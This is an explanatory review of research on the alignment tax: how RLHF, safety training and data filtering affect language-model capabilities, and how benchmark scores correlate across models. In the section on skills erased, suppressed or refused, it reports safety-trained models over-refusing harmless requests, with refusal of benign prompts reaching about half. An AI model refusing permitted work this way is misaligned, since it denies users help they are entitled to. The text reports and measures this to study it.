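Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 44,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful answer. The model's average score on five tests fell from 76.86 to 71.51, a tax of 5.35 points. Instruction following fell by almost 10 points and general knowledge by less than 3. These drops are measured against a model that Meta had already aligned before releasing it, so they show the tax on a second round of alignment.

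### From small models to GPT-4

Early experiments at Anthropic suggested that the tax disappears as models grow. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried a very light form of alignment on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They put a long prompt before each request, containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made small models worse at programming but did little or no harm to large ones.

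A year later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF, the method named in its title. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that this network scores highly. The smallest models lost much of their ability on standard language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before RLHF when answering without examples, and about as well as before when the prompt included a few solved examples. Much of the improvement probably came from making existing skills easier to use, because examples in the prompt did the same for the unaligned models.

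Size alone does not prevent the tax, however. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that RLHF made even the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for stories and translating French into English. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF updates removed most of the losses and lifted the story-ending score above GPT-3's, though reading comprehension and translation stayed somewhat below. A stronger penalty for moving away from the model as it was before RLHF substantially lowered human preference scores and never fully restored reading comprehension, so the size of the tax depended on the remedy.

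For GPT-4, the alignment tax on exam questions was close to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. But exam scores don't measure calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and calibration became much worse after RLHF. On a sample of questions from many academic subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

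A poorly calibrated model may still contain the information needed to tell which of its answers are likely to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found similar miscalibration in an Anthropic model after RLHF. Changing the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, largely corrected it.

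### Averaging the old and new models

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared remedies that do not need the pretraining text. The researchers first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations so that it could follow instructions, and used the result as the reference model. For the alignment stage, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 requests, a second network scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best answer to each request. They then repeated the process with new requests.

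As the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose, reading comprehension and French–English translation steadily declined. Common-sense reasoning improved at first, then declined. Lin and colleagues tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising answers that differed from the reference model's. All four methods reduced both the tax and the alignment score.

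Nearly all of them gave a worse tradeoff than simply averaging the two models. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the reference model and θ₁ for those of the aligned one, the averaged model has parameters

(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run and keep the best.

Averaging can work partly because losses usually curve. In the earlier example with two parameters, that curvature is why the halfway point kept most of the new skill and undid most of the damage.

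Lin and colleagues give another explanation. Two networks that do similar tasks often rely on partly different features of the input, each of which sometimes misleads. Averaging the networks combines their features, which are less likely to mislead all at once. In a simplified classifier, if each network uses n features and they share s of them, the average is as accurate as one network with

2n² / (n + s)

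features. With 20 features each and 10 in common, it does as well as a network with about 27. The benefit disappears when the networks use identical features or the tasks have nothing in common.

This led them to expect the largest benefit in the early layers, where different tasks are likely to use the same basic information about words. They divided the 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the alignment score and the language test scores, so the fully trained model had not yet reached the tradeoff curve.

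Their layer-wise method gives each of the three groups its own α. It keeps the mean of the three fixed and adjusts them so that the averaged model assigns high probability to the aligned model's best-scoring answers. Using six or nine groups worked slightly less well. When Lin and colleagues applied the method to the released model Zephyr-7B-β, its win rate against GPT-4 in answering everyday requests rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but none came at the expense of another. The method reduced the tax without eliminating it, and they did not determine how low the tax could go.

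Averaging has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of merging the models after training. These lowered the win rate on everyday requests by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points in two Qwen models and raised it very slightly in a Llama model. Lu and colleagues got better results by merging throughout training, adding at each step a tiny part of the change that earlier instruction training had made to the parameters. Compared with ordinary preference training, this improved both the average test score and the conversation ratings of all three models.

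The same experiments also show that a tax is not inevitable, even without a remedy. Ordinary preference training left the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average test score unchanged at 41.8. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 57.3 to 58.4 and Llama's from 57.7 to 58.0. Some individual skills still declined. For example, the smallest model's tool-use score fell from 70.8 to 67.5.

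### Choosing which preferences to train on

Some pairs of answers do far more damage than others. Kim and colleagues looked first at how strongly the reference model prefers one answer. More training on a pair where it strongly prefers the right answer changes the parameters but teaches little, while reversing a strong preference for the wrong answer takes a large change. They therefore expected the least damage from pairs where the model has only a slight preference.

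They tested this by dividing the training pairs into five equal groups by this measure, giving preferences for the right answer more weight, and training a separate Llama model on each group. The model trained on the weakest preferences lost 0.08 points of general capability, while the one trained on the strongest lost 3.48. The first model's alignment also improved more than the second's. Since the groups were the same size, the difference did not come from the amount of training.

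The full method uses two more measures. Pairs whose answers differ greatly in length rank as risky, because the model may learn mainly about length. Pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of the general tests also rank as risky, because they turned out to teach less about human preferences. The method adds up the three measures and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. The table shows, in percentage points, the alignment tax and then the gain in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

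| Model and training goal | All pairs: tax / gain | Random 5%: tax / gain | Selected 5%: tax / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Simply training on fewer pairs removed half or more of the tax, but it also reduced the gain. Selecting the pairs removed between 83% and 91% of the tax and increased the gain, slightly in some cases and substantially in others, so the models trained on all the pairs were well inside the tradeoff curve. The smallest remaining tax, 0.13 points, is about what one more wrong answer on the programming test would cause, since that test has only 164 problems. The gains may overstate how much the models' own answers improved,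 because recognising the preferred answer is easier than writing one.

### Safety training of reasoning models

The largest taxes have been measured in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model trained by other researchers, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired every request with the same short thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought written by another model. Reasoning accuracy is the average score on three tests in mathematics and science.

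| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Their results for other models fit that conclusion less well. Training on SafeChain lowered the science score of LIMO-32B by 8 points without making it safer. It lowered the score of a DeepSeek model by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's chains of thought, and Huang and colleagues suggested that training does less damage when the text resembles what the model would write itself.

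*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With the original DirectRefusal examples, the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten ones, it fell only to 48.7%, and the model responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% with the originals. This agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found about forgetting, since both methods keep the training answers close to the model's own.

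When Xie and colleagues used the rewritten examples to train only a small set of added parameters, accuracy was 59.2% and safety was 98.7%, so there was no average tax. This result needs to be replicated, because training on the original examples under the same settings left all three safety scores exactly the same as before, which suggests that something went wrong in the comparison.

A third approach trains on safety and reasoning together. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes from each safety update the part that would immediately make reasoning worse, much as PCGrad does for conflicting tasks.

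After this training, the average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge tests rose by 1.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 in one with 7 billion, and rose by 0.5 in one with 14 billion. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer can move the average by 0.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell more than its average did, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Average safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points. In DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the general knowledge score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%.

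These scores also do not measure how much more the models might have improved if all their training had been on reasoning. Their training included reasoning problems throughout, but safety training took up part of it.

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. Training s1.1-32B to reason raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without thinking first. Turning thinking on increased the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across the four model sizes tested.

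But reasoning training does not have to make a model unsafe. Latif and colleagues also examined OLMo 3, a family of open models. Before alignment, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in one test. The rate was 7.6% for the version trained to think first and 3.9% for the version trained to answer directly. The two versions also had different training data, so thinking may not explain the gap. The researchers made a separate model's answers safer with 30 training requests, while largely preserving its accuracy in mathematics.

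### Skills erased, suppressed or refused

A model can score lower after alignment for three reasons. Training may have erased the skill from the model's parameters. It may have suppressed the skill, so that the model still has it but no longer uses it in response to ordinary prompts. Or the model may refuse to answer. Only erasure means the model has lost an ability, and developers sometimes erase a dangerous skill on purpose.

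Refusals are the easiest to detect, because researchers can count them. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and then begins to refuse 20% of all questions at random, its score falls to 72%, a tax of 18 points with no loss of knowledge. Safety training can cause many such refusals. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the original model answered every request in a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. After training on DirectRefusal, it answered only half.

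Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by including harmless requests in the safety training. Their model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training, 47.7% after training without harmless examples, and 22.3% after training with them. Adding the examples also lowered average safety from 99.0% to 96.1%, so there was still some tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

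Researchers can test for suppression by changing the prompt without changing the parameters, for example by adding solved examples, asking for longer reasoning or putting the question in another language. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) found that translating a prompt could bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. It argues that fine-tuning often changes which task the model infers from a prompt, while its ability to do the original task survives. If a new prompt restores the skill, training did not erase it. The skill may also survive when every prompt tried fails, since an untried one might work.

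Brief retraining can also test whether a model still has an ability it has stopped using. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten safety examples, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Ten examples cannot teach a model to recognise hundreds of different harmful requests, so it must already have been able to recognise most of them. Researchers could test a seemingly lost reasoning skill the same way, by comparing how many examples the model needs to regain it with how many a similar model needs to learn it for the first time.

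Some of the reasoning tax may well be suppression. DirectRefusal repeats the same short thought 1,000 times, which could teach a model to stop thinking early on every kind of question. Test conditions can also distort the scores. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that point gets no credit. On a broad knowledge test, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% even before safety training, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model probably lost credit on many questions it could answer because it ran out of tokens or didn't use the expected format.

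### Whether the tax is necessary

Pretraining text, model averaging, better-chosen preference pairs and rewritten safety examples each removed a large part of the safety tax from networks of unchanged size, so most of the measured tax was a side effect of the training method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but these experiments do not show that it is inevitable. The survey also notes that the remedies available at the time left a slight tax. The remaining tax may come from limited capacity or from methods that researchers have yet to improve, and nobody has established a minimum.

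A small part of the tax is necessary, because a model cannot give two different answers to the same prompt. On internet forums, a question is often followed by an insult or a joke. A model that responds helpfully instead must get worse at predicting what people post there, just as no program can pass both date tests without knowing the writer's country. The conflict disappears if the prompt shows whether the user wants a forum thread or an assistant. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent also scores lower on any test that requires the recipe. Neither conflict requires the model to get worse at mathematics or at designing experiments.

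Developers of a self-improving system could also keep the alignment tax from accumulating across generations. They could save a copy of each model before aligning it, train the next model from that copy, and then align the new model. Each released model would then lose capability from only one round of alignment training.

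## How scores on different tests move together across released models

Training experiments show what one change does to one model. Another way to look for tradeoffs is to compare many released models on many tests. If getting better at some skills made a model worse at others, models unusually good at programming would tend to be unusually bad at something else.

### The general factor in people

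In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained this. Later researchers found the same pattern across many tests and populations. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores. When researchers extract this dimension from separately designed sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95.

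A general factor of this kind doesn't have to correspond to any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it could arise if each test drew on many small abilities, some of which other tests also used. In another theory, mutualism, abilities help each other develop, as when reading helps someone learn history.

### What a tradeoff would look like in the scores

The correlation between two tests is +1 if plotting models' scores on one against their scores on the other gives a rising straight line, −1 if it gives a falling straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. To calculate it, researchers standardise the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then multiply each model's two standardised scores and average the products. Some studies use the models' ranks instead of their scores. A correlation matrix is a table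 showing the correlation between every pair of tests.

Suppose skills were strictly zero-sum, so that every model's standardised scores on K tests added up to the same total. The variance of that total would be zero. It also equals K + K(K − 1) × r, where r is the average correlation between pairs of tests. Therefore

r = −1 / (K − 1).

The average correlation would be −1 for two tests, −0.25 for five and about −0.09 for twelve. It is only slightly negative with many tests because each gain can be offset by small losses on all the others. If only some skills competed, the average could be positive, but competing skills should still be negatively correlated among models with equal resources.

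Principal component analysis summarises the whole matrix. It finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most between models, which is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. If all K tests have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component accounts for a share

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

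of the total variance. For twelve unrelated tests, this is about 8%. For twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79, it is about 81%. Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and then divides up only the rest, called the common variance.

### Almost every pair of tests is positively correlated

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests in 2024. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that the mean correlation between tests was 0.73 and that the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at about 0.6. As Krakauer notes, Ilić and Gignac thought the scores were better described as achievement, meaning what the models had learned, than as intelligence.

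The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's coding score is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as another mathematics score. Some of these correlations are based on only a few models.

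Zhu examined more recent models, using scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The firm runs every test itself under the same conditions. Twelve tests covered science questions, coding, following instructions and simulated professional work, and 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all of them. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

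The same pattern appears in a much larger set of mostly smaller, openly available models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that scores were positively correlated for all 15 pairs of tests.

These results cover only skills that someone thought worth testing, which are often the skills that developers try to improve. A matrix of exam scores would not have shown, for example, that GPT-4's calibration got much worse during alignment, because its exam scores stayed level.

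### Newer models have more of everything

Two skills can compete and still be positively correlated across models. Newer models have usually been trained with more computing power, more data and better methods than older ones, so they can do better at both skills.

Differences in overall capability can hide a tradeoff between two skills, as the circular tradeoff curve x² + y² = R² illustrates. Suppose two older models have R = 5 and skills of (3, 4) and (4, 3), while two newer ones have R = 10 and skills of (6, 8) and (8, 6). Within each generation, the model that is better at one skill is worse at the other, and the correlation is −1. Across all four models it is +0.66. Similarly, a tradeoff between growth and egg production can be hidden when animals that find more food put more into both.

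Subtracting each generation's average from its models' scores removes the shared improvement and brings the correlation back to −1. Similarly, for real models, researchers predict each score from a model's release date or size, then analyse how far the actual scores fall above or below the predictions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this method to 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, measuring size by number of parameters. The table compares the results with those of the other studies.

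| Study | Effect removed | Quantity measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Sha and Zhao | Model size | Correlation between one mathematics test and one reasoning test | about 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

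Most of the positive relationship remains after the adjustment. Some pairs in Kearns's data became slightly negatively correlated, but all 15 of Sha and Zhao's pairs and all ten of Krakauer's stayed positively correlated. Zhu's estimated fall of 14.9 percentage points in the first factor's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu used only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. A smaller share does not mean that any two skills are negatively correlated. Zhu's standard test for the number of factors still indicated only one factor after the adjustment.

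Models released at the same time differ in computing power, data and the skill of the people who trained them. Date and size don't capture all of these differences, so these results are not strong evidence against a general tradeoff. For example, suppose the four models in the example all came out on the same day, two from a poorly funded developer and two from a rich one. Adjusting for date would change nothing, and the correlation would stay at +0.66.

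Model size is also an imperfect measure of resources. It explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores on Kearns's individual tasks, and developers often keep the sizes of their strongest models secret. Zhu could include training compute for only 58 configurations. Adjusting for both date and compute lowered the first factor's share by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points for date alone. Zhu attributes the smaller drop to overlap between the two measures.

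Correlations between released models can't show whether skills compete when resources are fixed. Experiments that hold resources fixed are a better guide. The unadjusted correlations still matter for self-improvement, because a self-improving AI would be trying to continue the progress that gave newer models more resources of every kind, and so far that progress has raised most measured skills together.

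### How selection can create a negative correlation

Sha and Zhao found negative correlations between six of the 15 pairs of tests in a smaller group of 188 models, many of them well known, for which more detailed scores were available. The strongest, −0.64, was between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Adjusting for model size barely changed this correlation. Across all 4,576 models, however, the same two tests had a correlation of about +0.5.

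The choice of models could produce a negative correlation between scores without any tradeoff. Suppose that half of all models are good at mathematics, half are good at stories, and the two skills are unrelated. If every model becomes well known except those that are bad at both, a well-known model that is bad at mathematics must be good at stories, and the correlation between the two skills among well-known models is −0.5.

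Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or differences in training style may explain their result. They also found that the negative correlation was weaker in larger models, at −0.68 among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among those with more. They take this as a sign that larger models have more capacity to do both tasks, which is what we would expect if skills compete for a model's fixed capacity.

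### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in models' test scores. The first component of Epoch's data accounted for about half the variance and had a positive weight for every test. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of agents, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company. Tests of understanding videos and visual puzzles had negative weights, as did the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems.

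A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham thought this matched Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

The negative weights do not themselves show a tradeoff. The second component must have some negative weights because it has to be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive. With two positively correlated tests, for example, the second component is always the difference between the standardised scores, whatever caused them to differ. "Claudiness" means that Claude models were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. This could happen if Anthropic put more work into agents, in which case mathematics would be weaker because that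 work went to agents instead.

### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer concluded that once the general factor is removed, skill in one area comes at the expense of another. He took 19 models' scores on five tests, removed the first component (the general factor) and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24.

But the method itself produces negative correlations. The first component gave nearly equal weight to each of the five tests, so removing it leaves scores that add up to almost zero for every model. In this zero-sum case, the average correlation for five tests is −0.25, even if no skill harms any other. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (+0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (+0.53).

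Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened over time. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Its share fell to 80% among seven models released in the next six months, and to 64% after September 2024, as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 arrived.

The last figure comes from only four models, too few to test whether the change was more than chance. The mean correlation between tests was still positive, at 0.43. By then, the best models were close to full marks on some of the older tests, so the small differences between their scores may have been largely noise, which would weaken the correlations. Zhu's figure of 79.4% for 96 configurations in July 2026 does not suggest a continuing collapse, though the tests and the range of models were different.

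*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unreliable such small samples can be. It compares tests of how safely AI agents behave. Results from seven models suggested a tradeoff between two of the tests, but it did not persist in a larger group. Even there, leaving out a single developer's models could make the difference between a correlation of −0.22 and one of +0.39.

Larger samples give better evidence that models differ in more than overall ability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each test described the scores well. They also found that scores on one test can improve with scale while scores on another get worse, and that training after pretraining can raise scores on some tests while lowering them on others. This agrees with the experiments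 in which fine-tuning on mathematics damaged other skills. However, many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

Sha and Zhao found that the strongest models on the same leaderboard differ in more ways than those just below them. Their measure of this equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 6 if six components contribute equally. It was about 1.4 among fairly strong models and 2.5 among the strongest. They attribute the increase to differences in training, as some developers concentrate on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions.

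### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor in AI models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each skill.

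AI's history contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. Burnham considers "Claudiness" slight evidence for the contingent world. He thinks developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, but such training might still improve other skills.

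The deep and contingent worlds differ most clearly in what should happen to a skill that no developer has targeted. In the deep world, that skill should improve along with the general factor. In the contingent world, it should stay about the same while the targeted skills improve, so its correlation with them should be close to zero. It should not get worse in either world, so a decline would be a sign of a tradeoff or of a training method that damages skills nobody is checking.

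Burnham therefore proposes finding an unusual test that no model could have seen in training and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which tests are unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which could make the contingent explanation look stronger than it is.

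In the contingent world, he writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." General improvement would still be possible, but only while developers had the money, data and computing power to work on each skill. A system improving itself would also have to work on each skill.

### Tests of unusual skills

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, came close to Burnham's proposal by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. The model has to complete a grid of patterns, find hidden tokens without reopening boxes that earlier searches have ruled out, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks. The deep explanation predicts this result if developers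 had not trained for the three tests.

When the models had to solve the grid puzzles as images, however, their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ordinary average. This could mean that abstract visual reasoning is a separate skill, as the contingent explanation predicts. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.57 and +0.68.

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested the creativity of 83 models on tasks from 67 datasets in six areas, including humour, storytelling and science. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six areas. The overall creativity score correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.55 with a test of letter puzzles that use unfamiliar alphabets.

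If developers have worked less on creativity than on mathematics and coding, these moderate correlations suggest that some of their progress carried over to creativity. But developers also train models to write well, and many of the creative tasks had been public for years, so models may have been trained on creativity directly. Training on many kinds of writing at once could also explain the single creativity factor. Beaty and colleagues found that creativity was more general in models than in people on five tasks given to both.

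A training experiment avoids much of this uncertainty because the researchers know which skills they targeted. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved the other skills they tested, as the deep explanation would predict, but supervised fine-tuning on the same questions damaged many of those skills. How much training in one skill carries over to others may therefore depend on the training method as well as the skill. Developers could test this in their own models by keeping one skill out of training and measuring it in each new version.

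## How developers' choices shape capability profiles

A released model can be bad at something because training damaged the skill, because its developer never worked on it, or because a safeguard stops the model from using it. Only the first cause suggests a tradeoff between skills inside the model. All three can produce the same low test score, so finding the cause usually requires some record of how the developer trained and released the model.

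### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

The clearest evidence comes from researchers who deliberately leave a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

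The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of test about the filtered topics. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities, which they tested with questions on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Although the filtered models lacked facts about the filtered topics, they could still reason about them and use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one.

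O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, typically fail within a few hundred steps. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas the earlier methods had mostly hidden it.

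In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in computing power. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

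The model trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology. Its scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not change. Some of the loss in biology comes from imprecise filtering, since a medical article can contain useful sentences about cells. In models with 521 million parameters, removing words and phrases reduced biology ability less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

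These results are also evidence about whether subjects compete for a model's capacity. If learning medicine had made the model worse at physics or history, leaving medicine out of training should have made it better at them. Rathi and Radford found no such improvement, though they could have missed a small one.

### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

At a meeting with developers in early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with unusual openness to complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote badly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said the company had put coding and reasoning first, and he presented the result as a matter of resources, not a permanent direction. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes his hope that later versions would be "much better at writing than 4.5 was", referring to the older GPT-4.5.

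If GPT-5.2 did write worse than GPT-4.5, users lost writing quality they already had, rather than just missing out on an improvement. Learning to reason may have damaged the model's writing, or OpenAI may have given GPT-5.2 less training in writing than it gave GPT-4.5. Altman's account fits the second explanation better, but he did not present any measurements. Testing GPT-5.2's writing before and after its training in coding and reasoning would show whether that training made it worse.

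Like training in mathematics, training on visual tasks can improve skills a developer did not target. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised scores on two text tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. At an earlier stage, fine-tuning the model on visual examples designed by people had made it worse at generalising, and text examples alone had worked better. A developer therefore cannot always tell from a skill's name which training will improve it.

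Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training on every kind of task. If that is right, both "Claudiness" and the gap in GPT-5.2's writing result from what developers chose to prioritize.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to hold back a skill in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task together and reports "consistent gains in every domain".

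One of those gains was in breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this gain to security material in the data used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier says nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, though training it on security tasks is close to doing so. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

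Moonshot measured the effect of removing security data from training with a test in which the model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and must exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run its own code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

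The effect was much smaller than in the biology and medicine experiments, probably for several reasons. Those researchers filtered the text from the start, while Moonshot began with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. The hacking test also supplied the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer questions when given a relevant passage. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why something failed, and Moonshot continued to train those skills.

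Small general improvements can also add up to a large gain on a task with many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 89.6% of the time, it completes about 33% of exploits. At 97.9% per step it completes about 81%, and at 99% about 90%. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same effect could explain how the model's hacking improved so much while its score on Moonshot's test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%.

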